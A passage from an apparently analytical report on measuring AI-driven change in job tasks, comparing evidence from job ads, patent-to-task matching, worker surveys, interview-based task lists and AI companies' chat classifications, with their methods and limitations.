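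*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in unemployment insurance claims. The risk of unemployment in exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022 and levelled off after ChatGPT came out. In a simple regression, ChatGPT's release seemed to have a large effect on exposed occupations, but the effect disappeared once the regression allowed those occupations to respond differently to interest rates. However, the data cover only 22 broad groups of occupations, and interest rates were high in the same years that AI was spreading, so a regression can't cleanly separate their effects.

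Other evidence suggests that interest rates don't explain everything. *You're (not) Hired*, a Census Bureau working paper from May 2026, found that industries highly exposed to AI were not especially sensitive to unexpected changes in monetary policy. Such changes might explain up to a quarter of the relative fall in young workers' employment, and AI is one possible reason for the rest.

None of these studies shows that AI caused the changes in job ads. Most compare exposed with unexposed occupations, without identifying which employers use AI. Liu and Webber come closest to identifying them through requests for AI skills, but these mostly pick out firms that build AI or use it heavily, and miss those whose staff only use a chatbot.

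### Changes in what ads ask for

A few studies with weaker designs looked at the content of job ads or résumés. Fortune (2026) reported that the consultancy PwC analysed more than a billion postings and concluded that AI is turning entry-level jobs into jobs that beginners can't get, rather than eliminating them. That would be a change within occupations, but job requirements are different from tasks, and employers also ask for more when applicants are plentiful.

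Coresignal's *What 2.6 Million Job Ads Show About How Entry-Level Hiring Is Changing* (2026) reports that office jobs exposed to AI made up a larger share of American entry-level ads in the first five months of 2026 than a year earlier. Wang and colleagues found the opposite trend up to mid-2025. Coresignal sells job data, and its comparison of two short periods can't show whether the trend has reversed or the mix of websites has changed.

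*Generative-AI and the transformation of workforce* (Popa, Oprea and Bâra, 2026) found that mentions of AI skills rose sharply after 2021 while mentions of routine tasks such as data entry declined. The study pooled 157,552 ads from twelve public collections and one online service. Some collections contain only AI jobs, while another is a general sample from 2019. When the sources change from year to year, the skills requested will appear to change even if employers keep asking for the same ones.

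*NLP Occupational Emergence Analysis* (Nordfors, 2026) examined 8.2 million American résumés from August 2022 to January 2026 to see whether AI work was becoming an occupation of its own. A distinct AI vocabulary formed in early 2024, but the people who used it did not become a distinct group. They were data engineers, project managers and marketers who had added AI to their existing careers. If AI spreads this way, much of the change it brings should take place within occupations. But a new word on a résumé doesn't show that the person's tasks have changed, and the software these people used to write their résumés may have suggested the wording.

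### Consequences for a churn rate

In China, advertised work became less exposed to AI overall, though changes within occupations alone would have shown a slight increase. In the United States, changes within occupations captured perhaps two-fifths of the overall change in exposure. An indicator of AI's spread therefore needs to include shifts between occupations, and to report them separately because interest rates and slumps affect them most.

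Revelio's finding that 94 percent of task churn takes place within occupations and the Chinese result could both be right, though they seem to conflict. Churn counts every change in tasks, while average exposure moves only when the changes raise or lower it on balance. A high churn rate therefore needs a second figure showing whether the disappearing tasks are the ones AI can do.

Even that figure would be hard to interpret. When a task that AI can do disappears from ads, the employer may have automated it, or may have stopped mentioning it because every applicant now does it with a chatbot. Employers who use AI to make their staff more productive may advertise more of the work that AI can do.

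Job ads may also miss where tasks are changing most. In the New York Fed's regional business surveys, far more firms reported retraining workers in exposed occupations than cutting back on hiring. If the retraining changes these workers' tasks, shifts between occupations could look dominant in postings partly because postings miss changes within occupations among existing workers.

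## Matching patents to tasks

Job ads can show that employers are asking for a task less often, but they seldom show whether AI is the reason. Researchers who study patents instead start with descriptions of new technology and look for the tasks they resemble. If the tasks with the strongest resemblance later change the most, technology becomes a more likely cause than, say, a slump in hiring.

### Two ways to match the texts

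Michael Webb's method, which ranked programmers above 94 percent of occupations, uses a program to extract pairs of verbs and their objects from AI patent titles and compare them with pairs from O*NET's task statements. According to Brookings' *How patents can tell us what jobs AI is poised to disrupt*, Webb collected 8,000 pairs from 16,400 patents.

Suppose several patents have titles like "Method for detecting fraud in card payments", and the pair "detect, fraud" makes up 0.4 percent of all pairs in the titles. One of an auditor's tasks is to examine records and detect fraud, which contains the pairs "examine, records" and "detect, fraud". If "examine, records" never appears in the patents, the task's score is the average of zero and 0.4 percent, or 0.2 percent. The auditor's exposure is the average score of all the auditor's tasks, weighted by importance.

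Anyone can check why a task received its score, which is an advantage. But titles are short, so a patent called "Identifying suspicious transactions" could cover the same invention as a matching patent and still not match. A title such as "Training a neural network" matches almost no occupation's tasks, even if the trained network can do hundreds of them.

The other main method compares whole texts. In *Technology and Labor Displacement*, Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to sort task descriptions from the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, O*NET's predecessor, into routine (62 percent) and nonroutine. They then selected "breakthrough" patents, the 10 percent that differed most from earlier patents while resembling later ones. They turned each patent into a list of numbers by averaging the lists for its words, giving more weight to words that are common in that patent and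 rare in others. They did the same for each occupation's routine and nonroutine tasks. They then calculated the cosine similarity between each patent and each set of tasks, as the toolkit for job ads does, and kept only the closest 20 percent of matches.

One of these patents covers a system for processing transactions in medical savings accounts. Its closest match is the routine part of an insurance claims clerk's job, so the patent counts as labour-saving for claims clerks. The patent can match this work without mentioning claims, because words with related meanings have similar lists of numbers.

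A patent can count as labour-saving for one occupation and labour-augmenting for another. The patent on PCR, a technique for copying DNA, is closest to the nonroutine tasks of biochemists and the routine tasks of laboratory technicians, so the method classifies it as labour-augmenting for biochemists and labour-saving for technicians. This assumes that machines replace people in routine tasks and assist them in nonroutine ones, an assumption that language models have made much less reliable.

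Averaging the words also discards their order, so a machine that inspects a worker's output looks the same as a worker who inspects a machine's output. Newer language models avoid this problem because they process words in context. Researchers can also change what they match patents to. *Labour saving automation and occupational exposure* (2023) lists a method by Meindl and colleagues that uses O*NET's detailed work activities instead of its task statements.

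### From exposure to churn

Both methods measure what a technology might do to tasks. Neither measures task change, because the task descriptions stay fixed and only the patents vary. Kogan and colleagues' formula for labour-saving exposure, which they calculate for each occupation in each industry and year, makes this plain:

exposure = routine share of tasks × log(1 + sum of similarity scores)

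The sum covers the breakthrough patents granted to firms in that industry in that year. If 60 percent of a clerk's tasks are routine and the scores add up to 1, exposure is 0.6 × log(1 + 1), or 0.42. If the scores add up to 2 the next year, exposure rises to 0.66, even if the clerk is doing the same work.

To say anything about churn, researchers have to join exposure to later data on the occupation:

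later change in a task's share = a + b × exposure + other influences

The change in task weight on the left-hand side must be measured from job ads, surveys or O*NET, with all their delays and errors. If b, the coefficient on exposure, is negative, tasks that resembled new patents later lost weight, and b × exposure estimates how much of the change was associated with the technology. Patents can therefore help explain churn, or perhaps predict it, but they can't replace measuring it.

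Kogan and colleagues matched their scores to data on employment and pay instead of tasks. Comparing occupations within industries, they found that moving from the median to the 90th percentile of labour-saving exposure was associated with a 4.6 percent fall in total pay over the next decade. The same move in labour-augmenting exposure was associated with a 9.1 percent rise, mostly because employment grew. In occupations with more labour-augmenting exposure, new entrants earned more, but existing workers, especially older and better-paid ones, earned somewhat less. This would make sense if the new technology had changed what the job required, though earnings records can't show which tasks changed.

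Patents resembling the routine tasks of order-fulfilment clerks surged in the 1990s with online shopping, and the clerks' hourly pay then fell by about 20 percent relative to that of other clerical workers. The case is suggestive, but Kogan and colleagues point out that technology usually improves gradually, so their measure has no sharp breaks to match to a change in work.

### New job titles since 1940

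*New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) matched patents to new kinds of work, a measure closer to churn. When Americans fill in the census, they describe their jobs in their own words, and clerks look these up in an index of about 35,000 job titles. If a title that isn't in the index keeps turning up, managers decide whether to add it. They added "airplane designer" in 1950, "artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000 and "cybersecurity analyst" in 2018. The researchers compared successive editions of the index and discarded titles that were only rewordings.

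Researchers estimate that about 60 percent of American workers in 2018 had job titles added since 1940. The figure was 74 percent for professionals and 46 percent for production workers. These estimates are rough because the Census Bureau doesn't count the workers under each title. If 30 of an occupation's 100 titles are new, the researchers assume that 30 percent of its workers hold them. When they checked this against the full 1940 census, the number of workers in new titles rose with the share of new titles, but less than one for one.

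Autor and colleagues matched patents to job titles, which describe what an occupation produces, and to task descriptions, which list what workers put in. They count patents that resemble job titles as augmentation and patents that resemble task descriptions as automation. An example of augmentation is a 1999 patent on strengthening fingernails, which matched the occupation that includes nail technicians. An example of automation is a 1976 patent on an automatic mail-processing machine, which matched mail handlers.

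Augmentation patents strongly predicted which occupations would gain new titles, and automation patents did not, even though occupations with many patents of one kind tend to have many of the other. The researchers also used breakthroughs from two decades earlier to predict later patents, and the results support a causal link from augmentation to new titles. Factors other than technology also affect new titles. "Sommelier" entered the index in 2010 because more people wanted wine advice, and competition from Chinese imports slowed the arrival of new titles in the occupations it affected.

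The index has two serious gaps as a measure of churn. The Census Bureau seldom removes titles that may have died out, so the index can't show work disappearing. New work can also be recorded years late, because the index is published only about once a decade and a specialty has to become fairly common before it is included. AI is an example, since people were working on it long before 2000.

The same researchers' next paper counts workers more directly. According to MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*, it uses people's own descriptions of their jobs from the 1940 and 1950 censuses and from a large Census Bureau survey for 2011 to 2023. In the later period, 18 percent of workers had jobs introduced since 1970. This is consistent with the 60 percent figure, which counts from 1940 and depends on the assumption about titles.

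New work pays more than existing work done by similar people, and the premium shrinks as the work ages. The premium is four times as large for new work linked to technology as for other new work, and it lasts longer. A rising premium could therefore help identify new AI tasks that are in short supply. The job descriptions people write in the survey could also be a faster source than the index. The survey runs every year, so researchers with access to the answers could look for a growing cluster of unfamiliar titles without waiting for the Census Bureau to approve them.

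### From patents to job ads

Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues (2024), in *The Diffusion of New Technologies*, followed particular technologies instead of matching patents to tasks. They searched about three million US patents for two-word phrases that were not in use before 1970, such as "cloud computing", and kept those that appeared in heavily cited patents. They then used Wikipedia pages to filter out phrases that did not describe a technology, which left 1,286 technologies. They looked for these in companies' calls with investors and in job ads from 2010 to 2019, and found 51 million ads that mentioned at least one.

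In a manual check of 1,000 of these ads, 91 percent of the mentions of a technology concerned something the worker would do. That figure excludes the first and last 50 words of each ad, where employers tend to describe themselves. The remaining mentions are therefore reasonable evidence that a technology has reached people's work, though they don't show which older tasks it displaced.

Time is counted from a technology's "emergence year", the year it first reaches 100 patents, adjusted for citations, and then goes on to grow by at least 10 percent a year for five years. For machine learning, that year was 1994.

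| Step | Years after emergence |
|---|---|
| Five years of growth confirm the emergence year | At least 5 |
| Geographic concentration of job ads falls by 18.5 percent | 10 |
| The places that pioneered the technology lose their advantage in job ads | 34 (31 for low-skill jobs, 45 for high-skill jobs) |
| Job ads spread evenly across the country | 54 to 82 |

The last two rows are projections because the researchers had little data on technologies more than 30 years old. The 54-year estimate comes from following each technology over time, while the 82-year estimate also uses comparisons between older and newer technologies. The required skills also change slowly. In the emergence year, 57.1 percent of the ads are for jobs that typically need a degree, and 30 years later about 50 percent still are.

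The study doesn't give a typical delay between the first patents and the first job ads. Its job ad data begin in 2010, 16 years after machine learning's emergence year, so any earlier ads are missing. It also measures how technologies spread between places, and a technology could transform every programming job in San Francisco before reaching any in Ohio. And employers stop mentioning a technology in job ads once everyone uses it.

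### AI uses described in résumés

The closest thing to a churn measure built this way comes from Hampole and colleagues, who matched O*NET's tasks with descriptions of AI projects in résumés rather than patents. They chose résumés because many firms apply fairly standard algorithms to their own data and probably couldn't patent that work.

They searched online profiles for people whose job was to build or adapt AI for their employer. A language model then extracted more than a million uses of AI from about 500,000 positions. One use, from a JPMorgan employee's profile, was forecasting risk and fraud in car, card and home lending. A second model turned the uses and tasks into lists of numbers so their similarity could be measured, and a task counted as exposed to a use if the two were among the most similar 5 percent of pairs.

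The resulting exposure scores differ between firms. JPMorgan's AI projects in fraud detection and forecasting resembled the tasks of accountants and auditors, while Walmart's fraud projects resembled tasks such as analysing retail data for signs of theft. Two people in the same occupation can therefore have different exposure if their employers use AI differently. Webb's scores and most later ones do not account for this.

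The researchers then linked tasks to the skills listed in the same firms' job ads. When a task's exposure was one standard deviation higher, its share of the listed skills fell by about 2 percent over the next five years, compared with other tasks in the same occupation, firm and year. This result applies the equation above to real data and shows employers reweighting tasks within occupations. But the effect is small enough that survey error would easily hide it in any single occupation. For example, a task that accounted for 10 percent of the listed skills would fall to 9.8 percent.

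The estimate also depends on the method. Hampole and colleagues put the fall at 4.5 percent in the first version of the paper, released in February 2025, and at less than half that in the September revision. The data end in 2023 and the outcome is measured five years after the exposure, so the newest exposure they could test dates from 2018, and the result is about the AI that came before chatbots. The method also misses firms that buy AI from someone else, as most firms now do for language models.

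### Why concentrated exposure is different

Suppose that a programmer spends equal time coding and testing. One AI tool improves both tasks by 0.2 on some scale, and another improves coding by 0.4 and does nothing for testing. The average improvement is the same, but Hampole and colleagues' model predicts different effects. It uses two quantities, where e is the improvement for a task and w is the task's weight in the job:

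average exposure m = Σ w × e

concentration C = Σ w × (e − m)²

Both tools have an average of 0.2. Concentration is zero for the first and 0.04 for the second. In the model, a higher average reduces a firm's demand for the occupation, because AI substitutes for labour. Higher concentration increases demand, because workers can move their time to the tasks AI doesn't do and become more productive.

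The data support this. Over five years, a one standard deviation rise in average exposure cut an occupation's share of its firm's employment by about 14.5 percent, while the same rise in concentration increased it by about 7.5 percent. Management analysts and financial risk specialists had similar average exposure to AI for business analysis, but the exposure was more concentrated for management analysts. Under the model, they should therefore be less likely to lose their jobs to it.

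For churn, the model has an awkward implication. It also predicts how workers reallocate their time:

proportional change in time on a task ≈ −k × (e − m)

Here k is a positive constant. With the second tool, coding is 0.2 above the average and testing is 0.2 below it, so time moves from coding to testing. With the first tool, both tasks are at the average, so no time moves and churn is zero. Yet demand for programmers falls further with the first tool than with the second.

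For a given average exposure, churn is highest in the safest occupations. A churn rate would therefore be more informative if reported alongside the average exposure of the occupation's tasks. High exposure with high churn would suggest that workers are adapting, while high exposure with low churn could mean either that nobody uses the AI or that it is replacing whole jobs.

### How late patents are

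The US patent office usually publishes an application 18 months after the inventor files it, and a grant often takes more than two years. An application filed in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, would normally have become public in May 2024.

The methods add their own delays. Kogan and colleagues date patents by the year of the grant, and they need five years of later patents to identify a breakthrough. At the end of 2026, they can only assess patents granted by about 2021, before the chatbot era. If the office granted the November 2022 application in 2025, they would have to wait until 2030 to assess it. Kalyani and colleagues' emergence year also takes at least five years to confirm. Webb's method needs no later patents, so it could use applications as soon as the office publishes them.

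Even if patents can be measured quickly, they might not appear before tasks change. A firm can start using an invention before the patent is granted, as Kogan and colleagues note, or other firms may take years to adopt it. For the order clerks, the patents came well before the fall in pay, but an AI company can release a new ability to millions of people long before any related patent appears.

The larger problem is that most of what language models can do never appears in a patent. A company might patent a way of training a model that then drafts contracts, writes tests and answers customers. The patent would describe only the training, so text matching would link it to the work of AI engineers or to no occupation at all. Even the training method may go unpatented, because it is fairly easy to keep secret, and Autor and colleagues warn that patents over-represent inventions that are hard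 to keep as trade secrets. A law firm that works out how to review leases with a chatbot also has nothing to patent.

Hampole and colleagues' measure of AI use had a correlation of 0.9 with the adoption rates in a Census Bureau survey, but only 0.36 with firms' AI patents. Some of the gap arises because the first correlation is across groups of firms and the second is across individual firms. Still, a count of patents would be a poor measure of which firms use AI.

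### What could take the patents' place

Research papers come out much sooner than patents, often within weeks of the work, and report how well a system performs. But the results are usually benchmark scores, and someone has to decide which job tasks each benchmark represents. Cantarella and colleagues matched 383 benchmarks to human capabilities, which shows that this can be done, though only indirectly. AI companies also publish little about how their strongest models work.

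Model releases have exact dates and come with test results, but one release can raise exposure in hundreds of occupations on the same day. Kogan and colleagues could separate the effect of technology from other trends because patents arrived at different times in different industries. A general-purpose model reaches everyone at once, so researchers can rely only on differences between tasks.

Product notes look like the best replacement. When a software company announces that its accounting program now reconciles bank statements, the wording is close to an O*NET task, the date is clear and customers can use the feature almost immediately. Specialised software also reaches different industries at different times, which restores the variation that model releases lack. But no examiner checks that a feature is new or works, and companies announce the same feature more than once, rename it, and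 attach the word "AI" to things that hardly involve it. A researcher would have to save the notes as they appear, merge the duplicates and run the same matching model over the whole archive.

Researchers could test the idea fairly cheaply by matching product notes from 2023 and 2024 to tasks, then checking whether those tasks lost or gained weight in job ads over the next two years compared with other tasks in the same occupation. Unless the notes predict these changes better than a fixed exposure score does, there is little reason to collect them. The notes should also fail to predict changes between 2018 and 2021, before the features existed. If they do predict those changes, they are only picking out tasks that were already in decline. Even after a good result, researchers would need surveys and usage records to find out how many people use each feature.

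## Worker surveys and records of AI use

Patents and product notes describe what AI might do at work, so researchers have to survey workers or analyse their chats with AI systems to find out how many people use it and for which tasks. Surveys can include people who never use AI, but the answers depend on memory and question wording. Chat records contain the actual requests, but usually not the user's occupation.

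### Which tasks workers use AI for

The most detailed American figures come from Bick and colleagues, who surveyed adults aged 18 to 64 in August 2025, November 2025, February 2026 and May 2026, with about 5,000 respondents each time. They recruited from a commercial online panel and weighted the answers to match official labour force data. Workers typed in their job title, which software matched to an occupation. They then saw that occupation's ten most important detailed work activities from O*NET, ticked the ones that were part of their job, and marked those that generative AI regularly helped with. On average, workers ticked 4.7 of the ten activities as part of their job.

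By May 2026, 45 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs. Over the four survey waves, adoption was above 20 percent in four out of five occupations and above 70 percent in one in six. About 81 percent of programmers used AI at work, compared with 8 percent of receptionists. Adoption was above 20 percent for two in five tasks, above 50 percent for fewer than 3 percent of tasks, and never above 70 percent, so even in the occupations that use AI most, there is no single task that nearly everyone does with it. The highest rate was 61 percent, for reading documents to gather technical information, while nobody reported using AI to collect specimens from patients.

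These overall rates are probably too low, because people may not notice AI that is built into other software. The figures for single occupations can be wrong in either direction. Reported adoption was 61 percent among construction equipment operators and 49 percent among laundry workers, which is hard to believe. Bick and colleagues report any occupation with at least 20 respondents, and the standard error for a sample of 20 would be about 11 percentage points. Paid online survey respondents may also use AI more than others in the same occupation.

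Exposure scores only partly predict adoption. The strictest version of Eloundou and colleagues' score, which counts only tasks that a chatbot could speed up by itself, explains 7 percent of the variation in adoption across tasks. The broadest version, which also counts tasks that would need extra software, explains 44 percent. Across occupations, Webb's patent-based scores explain 23 percent. The largest errors are in clerical work. Exposure scores predicted that 54 percent of receptionists would be using AI, about seven times the actual share. Bick and colleagues suggest that fixed procedures, compliance rules and confidential data limit clerical workers' use of AI.

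Whether a worker uses AI for a task depends more on the worker than on the task. The task explains only 11 percent of the variation, and adding the worker's identity raises this to 44 percent. Bick and colleagues think people learn to use AI on one task and then apply it to others. Among current users, those who had been using AI six months earlier used it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users in similar jobs. Enthusiasts tend to start early, which could also explain this gap, so the researchers also compared workers whose other tasks were more or less suited to AI. A rise of 10 percentage points in a worker's use of AI on other tasks was associated with a rise of 5 to 7 points on a given task. If workers do learn this way, AI use could keep spreading for years even if the models stopped improving.

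### Why the mix of tasks hardly moved

Bick and colleagues also calculated each task's share of all the tasks that workers ticked, after grouping the tasks into 332 broader activities. The shares in November 2025 correlated at 0.977 to 0.985 with those in the other three waves. The mix of tasks therefore seemed to change little even though AI was in wide use.

This is partly what one would expect if AI speeds up tasks without replacing them. Bick and colleagues write the gain in output as

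gain = Σ (task's share of work × adoption rate × gain for each adopter)

If a task makes up 4 percent of all work, half of the workers who do it use AI, and those workers become 30 percent more productive at it, output rises by 0.6 percent without any change in task shares.

But the survey would have shown a stable mix even if work had been changing quite fast. Programmers see the same ten tasks in every wave, so new tasks can't appear in the answers. Changes in the time spent on a task don't appear either, because workers report only whether they do each task regularly. A programmer whose coding time falls from 50 percent of the week to 10 percent will still tick "writing code".

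The ten tasks depend on the worker's occupation, and this alone makes the shares similar from wave to wave. About 43 percent of American workers are in occupations whose O*NET lists include directing an organisation's operations, while only 2.4 percent are in occupations whose lists include editing documents. Even if everyone ticked boxes at random, directing operations would appear far more common than editing in every wave. The survey weights strengthen the effect because they tie the number of workers in each broad occupation to official figures, which change little in nine months.

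Churn can also be greater than a high correlation seems to imply. With a correlation of 0.98, the typical deviation from a straight-line fit is a fifth of the shares' standard deviation. If that standard deviation is 0.5 percentage points, which is plausible when the average share is 0.3 and the largest are around 4, the typical deviation is 0.1 points. If the deviations are normally distributed, adding up their absolute values over 332 activities and halving the total gives a share-weighted change of about 13 percent.

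Much of that would be sampling error. Each wave contains roughly 14,000 worker-activity pairs. If all 332 activities were equally common, two samples of that size from an unchanged workforce would differ by about 9 percent, and by somewhat less if some activities were much more common than others. Revelio's figures of 4 and 8 percent a year imply changes of 1 or 2 percent between quarterly waves, which are far too small to detect this way. The correlations therefore rule out a sudden, large change in American work, but they can't show whether churn has doubled.

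Churn within single occupations would be even harder to measure. The four waves include 13,920 workers, or about 3,500 per wave, spread over several hundred detailed occupations. The average number of tasks that workers ticked in each occupation correlated at only 0.69 to 0.80 between waves.

Better questions would help more than a larger sample. Bick and colleagues could ask workers how many hours they spent on each task last week, and what they now do for at least an hour a week that they didn't do a year ago. They could also survey the same people again a year later, so that differences between samples would not be mistaken for changes in work.

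### Interviews without a fixed list

Wang, Haupt and colleagues (2026), in *TaskNet*, started from workers' own accounts instead of a list of tasks. They used an interview system to ask 132 workers in six occupations about their everyday work, as Nordqvist (2026) explains in *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists*. Software standardized the resulting 2,726 descriptions and combined them into 202 task statements, which another 318 workers then rated for relevance and importance. O*NET's analysts accepted all 202, though the statements have not necessarily been added to the public database.

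Seventy-nine of the statements had no counterpart in O*NET, and 58 refined existing ones. TaskNet covered 89 percent of the tasks described by workers whose interviews had not gone into it, while O*NET covered 79 percent. The gap was smaller for job ads, where TaskNet covered 72.5 percent of the listed activities and O*NET covered 70.2 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O*NET Database* (2026). Employers apparently don't advertise some of the tasks that interviews reveal.

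Most of the 79 tasks missing from O*NET are probably old tasks that it had overlooked or described more broadly, so they should not all be treated as churn. TaskNet matched 75 percent of O*NET's 118 tasks for the six occupations, or about 88. Together the two lists contain about 197 different tasks, so list turnover between them is around 55 percent. But in a research post, Mercor, a company that recruits workers for AI projects, credited AI with creating or reshaping only five tasks, EconoTimes reports. Those five are 2.5 percent of TaskNet's list and include designing prompts and evaluating AI systems in software engineering, and reviewing AI-generated legal material.

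A second round of interviews with the same method would give a real churn rate, and it need not be expensive. Mercor has been recruiting workers for what it calls a more accurate version of O*NET, and its notices give an idea of the cost. *Truck Driver* offers $28 an hour for an online interview of up to 30 minutes, and the hourly rate is $17 in *Personal Care Aide*, $64 in *Software Developer* and $73 in *Lawyer*. TaskNet used an average of 22 interviewees and 53 raters per occupation. Paying each of them for half an hour at $45, the midpoint of the lowest and highest rates, would cost about $1,700 per occupation. That is $170,000 for 100 occupations, or $1.6 million for all 923 on which O*NET collects data, plus the cost of recruitment, software and analysts.

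The main difficulty would be false churn. If two independent rounds each missed 11 percent of tasks, as TaskNet's coverage suggests, list turnover would be about 20 percent even if the work had not changed. Rare tasks are the most likely to be missed. If a tenth of workers do a task and half of those think to mention it, the task has a one in three chance of not coming up in 22 interviews.

Researchers could reduce this error by showing the first round's list to the second round's raters. A task would then count as dropped only if workers said they no longer did it, not just because nobody mentioned it. Raters could also say whether they were already doing each newly listed task a year earlier, which would separate new work from tasks the first list missed. Repeating the exercise every year in 100 highly exposed occupations and 50 less exposed ones would be more useful for tracking the spread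 of AI than covering all 923 once.

### German workers and American employers

German research shows that surveys can detect task changes related to AI. In *AI, Task Changes in Jobs, and Worker Reallocation* (2024), Gathmann, Grimm and Winkler combined German workers' survey answers about their tasks with patent-based measures of exposure to AI and robots. Robots reduced routine tasks, as earlier research would predict, while AI reduced nonroutine tasks such as gathering information and increased more demanding routine work such as monitoring processes. Most of the change took place within narrowly defined occupations, and it grew stronger over time. Few workers lost their jobs, though many moved to new ones, often in less exposed industries.

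A churn indicator should detect this pattern, in which tasks shift but employment does not fall. However, the AI studied came before chatbots, and the link to AI depends on how well patents represent it. Such surveys are also infrequent. Germany's main one covers about 20,000 workers roughly every six years, so it is better suited to confirming a change than to giving early warning of one.

In the United States, the Bureau of Labor Statistics collects another kind of task description for its Occupational Requirements Survey. Its staff interview employers about what particular jobs require and write down the tasks critical to each job. Unlike job ads, these notes cover jobs that people already hold. They could be a good source for a churn rate if the bureau ran the same text-matching program over each year's notes and published the totals. For now it publishes statistics on physical demands,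 training and other requirements, but not the task text. Employers may also be slow to notice that staff have started using a chatbot for a task.

### How AI companies sort chats

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have all used language models to match chats to O*NET's descriptions of work. *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) did this for 200,000 anonymised conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot, and separated the user's goal from what the AI did. If someone asks how to fix a printer, for example, the user's goal is to repair equipment, but the AI's part is to give advice. Bick and colleagues compared data from all three companies with their own survey. For Microsoft, they used the data on users' goals. The last two columns of the table give shares of all AI use at work for the survey, and shares of all chats for the companies.

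| Source | What counts as one use | Most common activity | Ten most common activities |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | One message from the user, read together with the ten before it | Editing documents, 15.1% | 53% |
| Anthropic | A whole conversation | Designing computer systems, 16.7% | 46% |
| Microsoft | A whole conversation, which can be divided between several activities | Gathering information, 23.2% | 61% |
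| Survey | One worker using AI for one task | Directing an organisation's operations, 4.1% | 22% |

Even if the sorting were perfect, a task's share of chats would not be its adoption rate. Bick and colleagues break it down as follows:

share of chats = (share of work × adoption rate × chats per use) ÷ total chats

Suppose testing and documentation take up equal amounts of programmers' work, and 30 percent of programmers use AI for each. If testing needs six messages and documentation needs one, a count of messages will make testing look six times as important.

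The number of messages per use also changes as AI improves. The June edition of the Anthropic Economic Index (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a user typically goes through 13 rounds of messages to produce a blog post or article in ordinary chats with Claude. In Claude Code, which works more independently, the typical session for the same output contains one human request. If writers switched from chat to Claude Code, a count of messages would fall by more than 90 percent, even though AI was doing more of the work.

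### Why surveys and chat records disagree

A correlation of 1 between two sources would mean that they ranked and spaced the activities in exactly the same way. Most of the actual correlations are far lower:

| Comparison | 332 activities | 37 activities | 9 activities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey and OpenAI | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Survey and Anthropic | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Survey and Microsoft | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
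| OpenAI and Anthropic | 0.38 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| OpenAI and Microsoft | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Anthropic and Microsoft | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.04 |

Bick and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to missing information about occupations. O*NET's descriptions usually combine an action with its purpose in a particular job. An economics professor who analyses data with a chatbot is, in O*NET's terms, researching a topic in an area of expertise. But a classifier that has only the chat's text will probably choose "analyze data to identify trends", which is not on the professor's list. Classifiers therefore assign chats from people in all kinds of jobs to general descriptions such as editing, gathering information and designing computer systems. That would explain why editing was the most common activity in OpenAI's data.

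A few such activities cause most of the disagreement. One activity accounts for half of the total squared difference between the survey and OpenAI's data, and for more than 60 percent of the difference from Anthropic's and Microsoft's. Comparing the activities by rank, which limits the influence of extreme values, raises the correlations with the survey to between 0.35 and 0.57. Merging the 332 activities into 37 also improves the match, since it puts many similar descriptions into the same group. But Microsoft's data still match the others poorly, so the classifier's errors can't be the whole explanation.

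The users differ too. OpenAI's and Anthropic's data in this comparison leave out accounts provided by employers, and Claude is especially popular with programmers. The Anthropic data come from a March 2025 release, while the survey began that August. The sources also count different things. The survey counts a programmer once per task, whether they use AI all day or once a week, but the all-day user may generate a hundred times as many chats.

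The survey's figures aren't necessarily right. Editing accounts for only 0.1 percent of AI use in the survey, largely because so few respondents have it on their task list. A manager who edits a memo with a chatbot has to report it under another task or leave it out. Chat records are better at showing which actions people ask AI to perform, and the survey is better at showing those people's occupations.

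Misclassified chats can distort research that uses chats to score occupations. If the classifier assigns a nurse's editing to professional editors, editors will look more exposed to AI than they are, and nurses will look less exposed. Dodini and Smith used Anthropic's scores in their study of job postings, as did the New York Fed in its own, so such errors may have affected their results. In a churn rate, a change in who uses the chatbot could look like a change in the work people in an occupation do.

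Anthropic now has the data to test this explanation. In spring 2026 it surveyed Claude users about their jobs and linked the answers of about 9,700 of them to samples of their sessions. Managers were 23 percent of the respondents, but management tasks were only 4 percent of sessions. Anthropic suggests that managers use Claude for other parts of their work. If Bick and colleagues are right, the classifier may also file some management work under general headings. Anthropic could classify the same sessions with and without the user's occupation. If the share of management tasks rose sharply when the occupation was included, the missing occupation data would be the main reason for the gap.

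### The Anthropic Economic Index across editions

Anthropic has published several editions of its Economic Index since early 2025. At the start, people were using AI for at least a quarter of the tasks in 36 percent of occupations, a figure Stanford SALT Lab also quotes. In January 2026, Anthropic put the share at 49 percent, using pooled data from all the editions up to then.

That increase overstates how fast AI has spread. In pooled data, a task that has counted once stays in the total, even if nobody uses Claude for it again. A larger sample also includes more rare tasks. If one conversation in 100,000 concerns a particular task, a sample of 100,000 conversations has a 63 percent chance of including it, and a sample of 400,000 has a 98 percent chance. For a fair comparison, Anthropic would have to draw a sample of the same size for each edition and count only the tasks in that sample.

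The June 2026 edition measures different things because Claude sessions increasingly consist of long tasks that the AI carries out by itself. Anthropic concedes that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI. Anthropic now also classifies what each conversation produces. Overall, 17 percent of conversations produced explanations and 15 percent produced documents and reports. Documents and reports were the most common output of work conversations, at 20 percent.

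Anthropic also rates how much Claude decides for itself, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in ordinary conversations. About two-thirds of the gap arose because people delegated more when asking for the same kind of output, and the rest because they asked for different kinds of output. This breakdown resembles the shift-share decomposition of tasks, and Anthropic could repeat it over time. A rise in delegation for the same kind of output would suggest that AI was taking over more of the task.

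The people using Claude are changing as well. Early users were highly technical, while more recent ones bring tasks from lower-paid work. The share of programming chats could therefore fall because other people have joined, even if programmers have not changed what they do. Anthropic also switched from seven-day samples to continuous sampling, which affects comparisons over time. On 14 April 2026, the day before the American filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A seven-day sample from that week would have made tax work look much more important than one taken a month later.

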